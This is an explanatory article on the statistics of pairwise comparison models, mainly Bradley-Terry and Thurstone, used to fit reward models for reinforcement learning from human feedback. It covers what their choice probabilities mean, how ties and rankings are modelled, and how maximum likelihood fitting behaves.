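# Interpreting the outputs of pairwise comparison models used to learn reward functions

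## From human comparisons to a reward function

A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent might do, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a program so that its actions receive higher numbers. For many tasks nobody can write the reward function down, so researchers estimate it from human judgements, most often about which of two items is better. They fit a statistical model of choice to these comparisons, usually the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The fitted model gives a score for each item and a number between 0 and 1 for each pair of items. The number for a pair looks like a probability, but it is less clear what it is a probability of, or whether the scores measure how good the items are.

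### Why people compare rather than rate

Some tasks come with a reward function, such as the points in a video game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes tasks that don't, such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. The designer would have to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a rough definition could satisfy it while leaving the table dirty. Written answers raise the same difficulty. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert puts two short poems about a goldfish side by side and asks which is better, a question no calculation can answer. He adds that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves, which is a reason to ask them for judgements as well as demonstrations.

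A judge could still give each answer a mark from 1 to 5, but one judge's 4 is another's 3, so average marks reflect the judges' marking habits as well as the quality of the answers. To measure how much this matters, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same experts both compare and rate the same 150 Chinese paintings, which were split into three categories with five experts each. Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when the experts compared paintings and 0.697 when they rated them. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, which by itself would make a ranking more stable, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements.

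It is less certain that comparisons save time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed eight people, who took an average of 10.2 seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image and about 9.5 seconds to make a comparison. A comparison requires reading two captions, which offsets most of the time saved. Any two of these people gave the same answer to 95% of the comparisons in one task, but those comparisons were easy because the items were an average of 2.57 points apart on a five-point scale. Agreement fell to 90% where the average gap was 1.16 points.

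Comparisons have their own faults. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a paper about language models as judges, links side-by-side judgement to a preference for responses in a certain position, a preference for longer responses, and cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Many teams accept these faults because people find comparisons easy to make.

### From comparisons to a trained system

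*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the sequence of steps that later work followed. The researchers first trained GPT-3, a language model, on answers that hired labellers had written to a range of prompts. They then asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The labellers who produced this training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

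The team fitted a reward model to these comparisons. The model is a neural network, here a version of GPT-3 with six billion parameters, that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. They fitted it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under the model. The reward model is thus an estimate of a reward function that nobody has written down, and it can score responses that nobody has judged. This is useful because having people judge every action would take hundreds or thousands of hours. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with its environment, and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of a person's time.

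In the last step, the scores become the reward for reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because otherwise it may learn to produce responses that score well but aren't good. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

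A developer can also use the same scores without changing the policy, which avoids the compute needed to train it. The developer draws several responses to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this best-of-N sampling. He also notes that labellers often record how much better one response is than the other, on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, but that developers usually discard the grade and train only on which response was preferred.

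### The logistic function at work

Suppose that a reward model gives three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, the scores 2, 1 and −1. The Bradley-Terry model converts the score difference of a pair, *d*, into a choice probability by means of the logistic function:

σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The score difference between A and B is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. The results for all three pairs are as follows.

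| Pair | Score difference | Choice probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 |
| B over C | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 |
| A over C | 2 − (−1) = 3 | 0.95 | 20 to 1 |

Two responses with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. Swapping the responses in a pair gives the complementary probability, so if A is preferred to B with probability 0.73, B is preferred to A with probability 0.27. As the score difference grows from zero, the probability rises more slowly. The first unit adds 0.23, and the third adds only 0.07. Each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.718, because the score difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds, or log odds.

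### What 0.73 could mean

Christiano and colleagues compare their reward to the Elo ratings of chess players. The difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the probability that one beats the other, and the difference in reward between two clips of behaviour gives an estimate of the probability that a person chooses one over the other. The chess estimate can be checked by having the players play a hundred games and counting the wins. There is no such record for responses A and B, since real preference datasets typically contain a single comparison of any given pair, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. It is therefore unclear what, if anything, one would count to check a probability of 0.73, and researchers have answered this in different ways.

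The count could describe one labeller, who would choose A about 73 times in a hundred if she compared A and B on many separate occasions and forgot her earlier answers each time. Christiano and colleagues define their model this way. They treat the reward as a hidden quantity that explains "the human's" judgements, and their formula gives the probability that this human prefers a clip. People do sometimes change their answers. In *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, raters saw 12 comparisons a second time, at least eight questions after the first and with the two sides reshuffled. They repeated their answer in eight of the 12, though the sample is too small to establish how often people are consistent.

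The 73% could also be a share of people, where 73% choose A, 27% choose B, and each person might make the same choice every time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats this as the canonical reading, in which the model describes the choice of an annotator drawn at random from a population. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which concerns language models as judges, uses the same kind of target, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would prefer a given response.

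A forecaster would read the number differently again, as the model's confidence about a label it has not seen. Suppose a labeller is about to compare A and B, and the model, based on past comparisons, puts the chance that she picks A at 0.73. She may have no doubt about her choice, and every other labeller may agree with her. The number can still be 0.73 because the training data did not contain enough information to separate A from B more sharply. Lambert's textbook comes close to this reading when it describes the output as the "relative likelihood that the piece of text is chosen".

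Many users want the number to measure how much better A is. They read 0.73 as meaning that A is somewhat better than B, and 0.95 as meaning that A is much better than C. They want preference strength, which is how much better one item is than another for the person judging, as distinct from how often that person chooses it. Whitfill and Slocum separate the two with a pair of cases. In one, two responses are identical except that the worse one contains an obvious spelling error. In the other, the better response gives accurate health information and the worse one gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody picks the better response in both cases, so the choice frequencies are the same, but the stakes are very different. Other researchers do take the score difference as a measure of strength. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), a paper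 on helping people choose among options that differ on several criteria, defends using Bradley-Terry on the ground that, for the additive value functions it assumes, a difference in value can be meaningfully interpreted as intensity.

The most limited interpretation uses only the order. Since 0.73 is above one half, A ranks above B. Minni and colleagues take this view. They trained one network on ratings and another on comparisons, using a loss function other than Bradley-Terry's for the second, and tested both against human ratings. The two networks' rank correlations, which depend only on order, were nearly equal, at 0.887 and 0.880. Their ordinary correlations, which also depend on spacing, differed more, at 0.908 and 0.874. Minni and colleagues explain this by saying that a model trained on comparisons can learn relative order but not the scale. Zhao and colleagues also regard the units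 learned from comparisons as arbitrary, and they tie the ranking to a scale from 1 to 5 using ratings of paintings on which the experts agreed.

The figure 0.73 is not the chance that A is a good answer on any of these readings. Labellers choose the better of two responses, and Lambert notes that both may be wrong. The same caution applies to the Bradley-Terry ratings in *Video2World*, which estimate relative preference, not the percentage of tasks that a system completes.

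### Ordinal and cardinal scores

Economists distinguish between ordinal and cardinal information. Ordinal information gives only the order of things. The places in which runners finish a race are ordinal, because they don't show how much time separated the runners. Cardinal information also fixes the relative sizes of the differences. Temperature readings are cardinal. The zero point and the unit are conventions that differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 15 degrees Celsius, whichever scale is used to measure them.

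A model might give A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and −1. If the scores are ordinal, they give only the ranking, so 100, 1 and 0 would carry the same information. If they are cardinal, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, but we still need to specify whether the gap measures preference strength, the log odds of a choice, or something else. A scale that is cardinal for one of these need not be cardinal for another.

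When Ouyang and colleagues fit their scores, the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a human labeller will prefer one response to the other. If A scores 1 more than B, the odds that a labeller will prefer A are 2.7 to 1. They then use the score as the reward, which the policy is trained to maximise. Before doing so they shift the scores so that answers written by labellers average zero, but this does not change the differences. Lambert's textbook also treats the score in both ways. He derives the choice probability in full, then summarises a reward model's output with the question "How good is this whole answer?" In his lecture he criticises this habit, arguing that rewards and preferences are different sorts of thing. He accepts that treating them as interchangeable made the optimisation tractable, but traces many of the stubborn biases in RLHF to that step.

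## The Bradley-Terry model and other pairwise choice models

The logistic function is only one way to turn a score difference into a choice probability. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives the general form. Each item has a number, its worth, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = *F*(worth of A − worth of B)

where *F* is an increasing function that equals 0.5 at zero. This *F* is the link function. A logistic *F* gives the Bradley-Terry model. The cumulative normal distribution, written Φ, gives a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published 25 years before Bradley and Terry. The two models produce similar numbers, but they began as different accounts of why people's choices vary.

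### Thurstone's fluctuating impressions

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), considered one observer who compares the same two things many times, such as two specimens of handwriting, and doesn't always choose the same one. His explanation was that her impression of each specimen fluctuates, and that she picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment. He called the spread of these impressions the specimen's discriminal dispersion. An ambiguous specimen has a large one. His law converts the share of occasions on which she prefers A into a distance on a scale:

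S_A − S_B = x √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the scale values of the two specimens, and σ_A and σ_B are their dispersions. x is the position on a normal curve that corresponds to the observed share, so x is 0 for a share of 50% and 0.84 for 80%. r is the correlation between the two impressions on one occasion. A reader in a generous mood may think better of both specimens, which makes r positive.

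With a separate r for every pair, the equation has too many unknowns to solve, so Thurstone worked through five cases with different assumptions. In the simplest, Case V, r is zero and all the dispersions are equal. If that common dispersion is the unit of measurement, the distance is 1.414x, and the probability of choosing A is Φ((S_A − S_B)/1.414). Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a version with unequal dispersions to be more useful. Cattelan and most later writers nevertheless use "Thurstone's model" to mean Case V.

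Thurstone defined his scale as the spacing of items that makes a single observer's impressions follow a normal curve. He did not claim to have observed that they do. The unit of distance therefore comes from the observer's inconsistency. If she always gave the same answer for a pair, each item would be chosen 0% or 100% of the time, and the law would not give a finite distance between them. For a group of judges who each see a pair once, normality is an assumption, which Thurstone considered safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices.

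### Strengths and Luce's choice axiom

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the other model in 1929, in work on chess tournaments. Each player has a positive strength, and a player of strength *a* beats a player of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A player three times as strong as another has a 75% chance of beating them. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Bradley and Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952. If each player's score is the logarithm of their strength, their probability of winning is the logistic function of their score minus their opponent's.

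In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the Bradley-Terry formula from a rule about observable choices, without referring to impressions or noise. The rule, now known as Luce's choice axiom, is that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two items stays the same whatever else is on offer. If a person offered A, B and C chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, then under the axiom she chooses A over B with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, when offered only those two. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if each item's strength is defined as its probability of being chosen from the full set. Its probability of being chosen from any smaller set is then its strength divided by the total strength of that set, which for two items with strengths *a* and *b* gives the first a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

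The axiom seems to predict choices poorly when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a person chooses equally often between two poems, A and B, and we then add a copy of A with one comma moved. If she has no preference between A and the copy, the axiom implies that she would choose each of the three poems with probability one third, so B's share would fall from a half to a third. But she would probably still choose B about half the time.

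### Deriving both models from a fixed utility plus noise

Luce's rule and Thurstone's fluctuating observer are closely related. Suppose A and B have fixed utilities *u*_A and *u*_B. Each time, the judge perceives each utility plus random noise and chooses the item with the higher total. The model becomes Bradley-Terry if the noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability that the noise is at most *t* is exp(−e^(−*t*)). Write *a* for e^(*u*_A) and *b* for e^(*u*_B).

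1. The probability that B's perceived utility is below some value *x* is exp(−*b*e^(−*x*)).
2. The probability density of A's perceived utility at *x* is *a*e^(−*x*) exp(−*a*e^(−*x*)).
3. A wins at *x* if its perceived utility is *x* and B's is lower. Since the noise terms are independent, the two expressions multiply to give *a*e^(−*x*) exp(−(*a* + *b*)e^(−*x*)).
4. The total probability that A wins is the integral of this product over all *x*. If its first factor were *a* + *b* in place of *a*, the product would be a Gumbel density, whose integral is 1. The integral is therefore *a*/(*a* + *b*).
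5. Dividing top and bottom by *a* gives 1/(1 + e^(−(*u*_A − *u*_B))), the logistic function of the difference in utility.

If the noise is β times as large, the difference in utility becomes (*u*_A − *u*_B)/β, where β is the noise scale. Doubling both the noise and the utilities leaves every choice probability unchanged.

If the noise terms for A and B are independent and normal, each with standard deviation *s*, their difference is also normal, with standard deviation 1.414*s*. A wins when its advantage in utility exceeds the difference in noise in B's favour, which happens with probability Φ((*u*_A − *u*_B)/(1.414*s*)). With *s* equal to 1, this is Thurstone's Case V.

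Hamilton and colleagues recount Thompson and Singh's 1967 argument about which kind of noise to expect. The distribution of an impression approaches a normal curve if the impression is the average of many small stimuli, and usually approaches a Gumbel distribution if it is the largest of them. Comparisons of pairs could in principle distinguish normal noise from Gumbel noise, since the two predict slightly different probabilities, but they could never show that the noise is Gumbel. Yellott proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977) that other noise distributions give exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities for pairs. Gumbel noise is the only possibility once people also choose among three items.

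The scale of utility also depends on how the model is derived. Hamilton and colleagues show that the same probabilities follow without Gumbel noise if perceived worth has an exponential distribution whose mean is the strength *a*. The three responses from before, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and −1, and strengths of 7.4, 2.7 and 0.37. The gap between A and B is half the gap between B and C when measured in scores, but about twice as large when measured in strengths. Both derivations predict the same choices, so inferring preference strength from a choice probability requires a further reason to prefer one scale.

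Some derivations of the Bradley-Terry model assume nothing about how people choose. One starts with only the list of comparisons that took place and the number each item won. Many sets of probabilities would make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Among these, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the greatest entropy, meaning they add the least information beyond the totals. The model can therefore be a sensible summary of a set of comparisons even if the people who made them had no fixed utilities, so a good fit is weak evidence that they did.

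### What the formula assumes about annotators

Chess players vary in form from game to game, but it is less obvious what varies when an annotator compares two responses. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton note that the early papers on RLHF did not explain this, and they state three assumptions that lead to the formula:

- Every response to a prompt has a fixed utility.
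- Each annotator adds a personal bias to the utility of each response and chooses the response with the higher total. The same annotator would always make the same choice.
- The difference between an annotator's biases towards two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, the same one for every pair.

All the randomness here comes from which annotator receives the pair, whereas Thurstone began with one person who changes her mind. The third assumption can hold for every pair at once, because if each bias is an independent Gumbel variable with the same scale, every difference in bias is logistic. The difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. The sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic, but Sun, Shen and Ton point out that these two differences aren't independent. They also note that the formula would be the same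 if annotators didn't vary and the randomness lay in the comparison instead.

The third assumption is the hardest to believe, because it implies that the difference in utility between two responses varies across annotators by the same amount for every pair. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two responses that differ only in a spelling error. A preference for long answers or a dislike of jokes affects an annotator's view of both responses about equally, so these biases almost cancel and nearly everyone chooses the version without the error. In Thurstone's law, r is close to 1 for this pair, so a small difference in utility can produce near-unanimity. Bradley-Terry has no correlation term, so if 99% of annotators choose the correct version, the model has to assign the correction a score difference of 4.6, which is more than the gap between the best and worst of the three responses above.

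### Whether the choice of link function matters

Suppose people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the two odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, so people should choose A over C with probability 0.94. In the normal model, 80% corresponds to a z-score of 0.84, and twice that, 1.68, corresponds to a probability of 0.95. The two predictions differ by just over one percentage point. With a thousand comparisons of A with C, sampling error could move the observed share by 1.5 points in either direction.

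The two models are also hard to tell apart on real data. Cattelan reprints a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European business schools as places to study abroad. If each "no preference" counts as half a choice for each school, 65.7% preferred London to Paris and 71.9% preferred Paris to Stockholm. From these figures, Bradley-Terry predicts that 83.1% prefer London to Stockholm, and the normal model predicts 83.8%. The actual figure was 85.6%, with a standard error of about two points, so it is compatible with both predictions.

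Statisticians have long known about this similarity. Yellott recalls that Luce's 1959 book included a table showing almost identical predictions for pairs. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (2015) finds that coefficients fitted with a normal link are close to 0.625 times those fitted with a logistic link, so switching links mostly rescales the coefficients. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites earlier work by Stern suggesting that the exact choice of noise distribution matters little in applications.

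The two models make very different predictions when items are very unequal. If we add two more items, D and E, and each item beats the next with probability 0.8, Bradley-Terry gives E about one chance in 257 of beating A, while the normal model gives it about one in 2,600. Researchers would need a great many comparisons between very unequal items to tell these predictions apart. They would also need annotators who almost never press the wrong button, because neither prediction will hold if even 1% of choices are mistakes of this kind.

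Links that differ more from the logistic have larger effects on training, at least in simulations where researchers choose the true link. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) generated choices by averaging two logistic curves and moving them apart. At the greatest separation, a reward difference of 0.5 gives a choice probability of only 0.51, compared with 0.88 under the original logistic link. As the curves separated, performance fell for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula to train a policy without a separate reward model. A method that does not assume a particular link performed best throughout. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) used a linear link in simulated control tasks, and most of the methods that assumed a logistic link performed significantly worse than they had when the assumption was true. These experiments show that assuming a badly wrong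 link can harm training, but they don't establish which link describes human annotators.

### Ties and rankings

Annotators often have no preference, but the Bradley-Terry model gives ties no probability. Developers commonly discard such pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) instead tried two older extensions of the model in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge declares a tie when the difference she perceives is below a threshold. In their model, A wins with probability *a*/(*a* + ν*b*), where ν is at least 1 and grows with the threshold. Davidson (1970) made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. In his model, A wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b* + 2ν√(*ab*)), where ν is zero if ties never happen.

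The table gives both models' probabilities for a score difference of 1. In each model, ν has the value that Chen and colleagues use, which makes equally good items tie half the time.

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Ratio of A's wins to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.73 | none | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 4.4 |
| Davidson | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 2.7 |

Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, Davidson's keeps the ratio of wins that Luce's axiom requires, so the two models differ in what happens when a developer discards ties. If annotators behave as Davidson supposed, the remaining choices still favour A with probability 0.73. If they instead call a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold, as Rao and Kupper supposed, the probability rises to 0.81, and a Bradley-Terry fit will exaggerate the score difference. In either case, the fit describes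 only comparisons in which the annotator expressed a preference.

Chen and colleagues found that adding tied pairs reduced performance in translation and summarisation with ordinary DPO, but not with either tie model. In *TODO*, named after their training method, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) adopted the Rao-Kupper threshold and gave an example of the problem it addresses. A widely used dataset contains two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois that GPT-4 had given the same quality score, 8.5. One is still labelled "preferred", so a model without ties has to learn a difference that the scores do not support.

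The same thresholds can divide a scale into grades such as "slightly better" and "much better". *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) treats the Bradley-Terry, Thurstone, Rao-Kupper, Davidson and graded models as instances of one framework, and proves that in all of them the errors in the estimated scores approach a normal distribution as the data grow.

The usual extension to rankings is the Plackett-Luce model, which applies Luce's rule repeatedly. The judge chooses the best item from the full set, then the best of what remains, until all the items are ranked. For items A, B and C with scores of 2, 1 and −1, A comes first with probability 0.705, and B then beats C with probability 0.881, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.621. If the judge instead repeatedly chooses the worst item, applying Luce's rule to those choices gives the same ranking a probability of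 0.617. The probability of a ranking therefore depends on whether the judge starts from the best item or the worst. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, examined this question of reversibility for models with other kinds of noise.

### Comparing segments of behaviour

Short clips of a robot or a game contain many actions, so a model of how people choose between clips has to specify what they judge about each one. Christiano and colleagues summed the rewards within each clip, a total called the partial return, and applied the logistic function to the difference between the totals. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues (2022) proposed that people instead judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best possible from its starting point.

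Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal, and two clips start five steps away. In the first clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Each clip has a partial return of −2, so the standard model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. The best possible total from the start is −5. The agent in the first clip can still achieve this, so its regret is 0. In the second clip it ends seven steps from the goal, so its best possible total is −9 and its regret is 4. The regret model gives the first clip a probability of 0.98, which is closer to what most viewers would presumably choose.

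Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted people's actual choices better than partial return did, and that the choice of model affected how well the learned reward functions performed. A follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines the case where people judge by regret but researchers fit partial return. The researchers then mistake the fitted function for the reward, when it is an estimate of the optimal advantage, which measures how an action compares with the best available action. According to the paper, the two models agree if both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and if the outcome of each action is deterministic. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the exchange ends there. The choice of model matters more for robots and for conversations that continue.

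### Transitivity, cycles and models without scores

All pairwise models that give each item a single score restrict which combinations of choice probabilities are possible. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity means that, under the same assumptions, the probability of choosing A over C is at least the larger of the other two probabilities. For example, if people choose A over B with probability 0.8 and B over C with probability 0.7, they must choose A over C with probability at least 0.8. Models of the form Cattelan describes satisfy both conditions, because the score difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, neither of which is negative.

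The spelling error shows how the strong condition can fail. Let A be a copy of poem B with one misspelt word corrected, and C a quite different poem. Suppose people choose A over B 99% of the time and split evenly between B and C. The strong condition then requires that people choose A over C at least 99% of the time. A figure just above 50% seems more plausible, since A and B differ by only one word. At that figure the weak condition still holds, so the poems have a consistent order, but no set of scores can reproduce the probabilities.

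Bradley-Terry allows for cycles in the data, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and −1, three independent comparisons, one for each pair, form a cycle about 6% of the time. The model requires the two directions of the cycle to be equally likely, at about 3% each in this example. Hamilton and colleagues call this condition the product rule, and it is equivalent to requiring that the odds around any loop multiply to 1.

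*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs probabilities that violate this condition for four responses, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Response *b* beats *d* with probability 0.98, *d* beats *c* with probability 0.944, and *c* beats *b* with probability 0.644. The odds around this loop multiply to about 1,500, and even weak transitivity fails. Bradley-Terry still returns scores for such data, but they can mislead. In this example, the average log odds in comparisons of *a* and *b* with *c* and *d* favour *a* and *b*, yet the best-fitting scores give *a* and *b* the lower average. The probabilities are invented, so the example shows that such a reversal can occur, but not how often annotators' choices produce one.

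A developer who expects cycles can train a network that takes both responses at once and outputs the probability that people choose one over the other, as in Nash learning from human feedback. Such a network can represent any pattern of choices, including the loop above. It needs an added constraint to make the probabilities for A over B and B over A sum to 1, which Bradley-Terry guarantees. It also estimates only how often people choose A over B, without giving either response its own quality score.

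## Fitting a choice model by maximum likelihood

Whichever link function a developer chooses, the scores still have to come from the comparisons. Developers usually estimate them by maximum likelihood, as the InstructGPT team did. The probability that the model gives to a whole dataset is a product of thousands of numbers below 1, so developers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and reverse the sign so that a lower value means a better fit. For Bradley-Terry this gives

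L = −Σ log σ(s_winner − s_loser)

The sum runs over all comparisons, where s_winner is the score of the item the annotator chose and s_loser is the score of the item she rejected. L is the negative log-likelihood, usually called the loss in machine learning. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the winner's score is 1 higher, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

### Observed wins minus predicted wins

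Training algorithms lower the loss using its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes. If *d* is the winner's score minus the loser's, the gradient for one comparison is −(1 − σ(*d*)) for the winner's score and 1 − σ(*d*) for the loser's, as *COPR* (2024) derives. Suppose the model gives A a 0.73 chance of beating B. If A wins, the algorithm raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to 0.27. If B wins, it lowers A's score and raises B's in proportion to 0.73, because unexpected results have a larger effect. The Elo system for rating chess players makes the same adjustment after every game, as the course slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* point out.

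If an item's score rises slightly, the log-likelihood changes in proportion to the number of comparisons the item won minus the number the model predicts it would win. At the best fit, this difference is zero for every item.

If A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, the fitted model's predicted number of wins for A, 10σ(*d*), must equal 8. The choice probability is then 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1, and the score difference *d* is ln 4, or about 1.39. With only ten comparisons, this estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 1/√(10 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.79, so a 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.9, which corresponds to choice probabilities from 0.46 to 0.95.

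The formula for the standard error contains *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the choice probability. This term is the information that one comparison gives about the score difference. It is largest when *p* is 0.5 and shrinks quickly as the score difference grows. Measuring a difference of 5 as precisely as a difference of zero takes about 38 times as many comparisons, and a difference of 10 takes about 5,500 times as many. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) likewise notes that the data needed to fit a Bradley-Terry reward model can grow exponentially with the maximum reward.

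### Data with no finite best fit

If A wins all ten comparisons, the best-fitting choice probability is 1. No finite score difference *d* can produce that probability, so the predicted number of wins, 10σ(*d*), is always below 10. The total loss keeps falling as *d* increases, and is 0.067 at *d* = 5 and 0.0005 at *d* = 10. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe this as a drawback of the model and give a procedure for analysing the comparisons when it happens.

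Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 proved that a finite solution exists if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The solution is then unique once a convention fixes the zero point. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition using a diagram with an arrow from each item to every item it has beaten. The condition holds if and only if one can follow arrows from any item to any other.

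The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) gives finite gaps between all the scores only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses that it isn't enough for the comparisons to link all the items. Suppose that A and B have each beaten the other, that C and D have each beaten the other, and that A has beaten C once. These comparisons link all four items, but neither C nor D has beaten A or B. Raising the scores of A and B together therefore always improves the fit, so the gap between the two groups grows without limit while the gaps within each group stay finite. A single win for D over B would make all the gaps finite. A cycle of wins also meets the condition. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each, the best fit gives all three the same score.

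An item that appears in only one comparison breaks the condition, because it has either won or lost its only comparison. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) constructs a case with three items where, however large the dataset, there is a fixed chance that one item appears only once. If the algorithm then minimises the training loss completely, the loss on new comparisons can be arbitrarily large. With more items, the chance of this failure can come close to 1. The paper also notes that the estimates converge on the true rewards if the way of choosing pairs doesn't change as the dataset grows.

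### Penalties and early stopping

An analyst can guarantee finite score estimates by adding a penalty for large scores, usually λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. According to Stanford's course, this is equivalent to assuming in advance that each score comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The table shows how the penalty affects the scores of two items that annotators have compared ten times.

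| λ | Fit to 8 wins in 10 | Fit to 10 wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | difference 1.39, probability 0.80 | no finite difference |
| 0.1 | difference 1.34, probability 0.79 | difference 3.91, probability 0.98 |
| 1 | difference 1.08, probability 0.75 | difference 2.13, probability 0.89 |

The choice of λ has little effect on the mixed record but decides the result for the unanimous one. Analysts usually choose λ by testing how well different values predict comparisons kept out of the fit. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) keep the whole distribution of plausible scores instead of a single best value, which shows how uncertain each score is. Their method also starts from an assumed distribution of scores, which restrains extreme scores much as a penalty does. They consider this highly useful when comparisons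 are few or cover few of the possible pairs.

Developers of neural networks often stop training early, which keeps the score difference finite but makes its size depend on when training stops. With ten wins out of ten, equal starting scores and a small, fixed learning rate, the difference grows ever more slowly, taking about 145 times as many gradient steps to reach 10 as to reach 5. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) ends a round of training once the loss has changed by less than 10% for three steps in a row.

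Stopping very early affects the spacing of the scores as well as their size. *COPR* assumes that the reward model sees the data only once, and calculates how the scores of several responses ranked by an annotator change at the start of training. All the scores begin near zero, so each pair in the ranking raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, 0.5 times the step size. After one step, four ranked responses have scores of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the step size. The spacing is even whether the best response was much better than the others or only slightly better.

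Rankings create another risk of overfitting, because the comparisons within a ranking share a prompt and aren't independent. According to Lambert, the InstructGPT team dealt with this by putting all the comparisons from a prompt into one training batch and averaging their losses, so that prompts with long rankings did not dominate the fit.

### Frequencies that no scores can reproduce

Even when the best fit is finite, its predictions can differ from the observed shares for every pair. Suppose annotators compare three responses ten times per pair and choose A over B in 8, B over C in 8, and A over C in only 7. As calculated earlier, the first two results imply a probability of 0.94 for A over C, but the observed share is only 0.7. The best fit compromises by setting the gaps between A and B and between B and C to about 0.76 each. This gives a probability of about 0.68 for A over B and for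 B over C, and about 0.82 for A over C.

| Pair | Observed share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| B over C | 0.80 | 0.68 |
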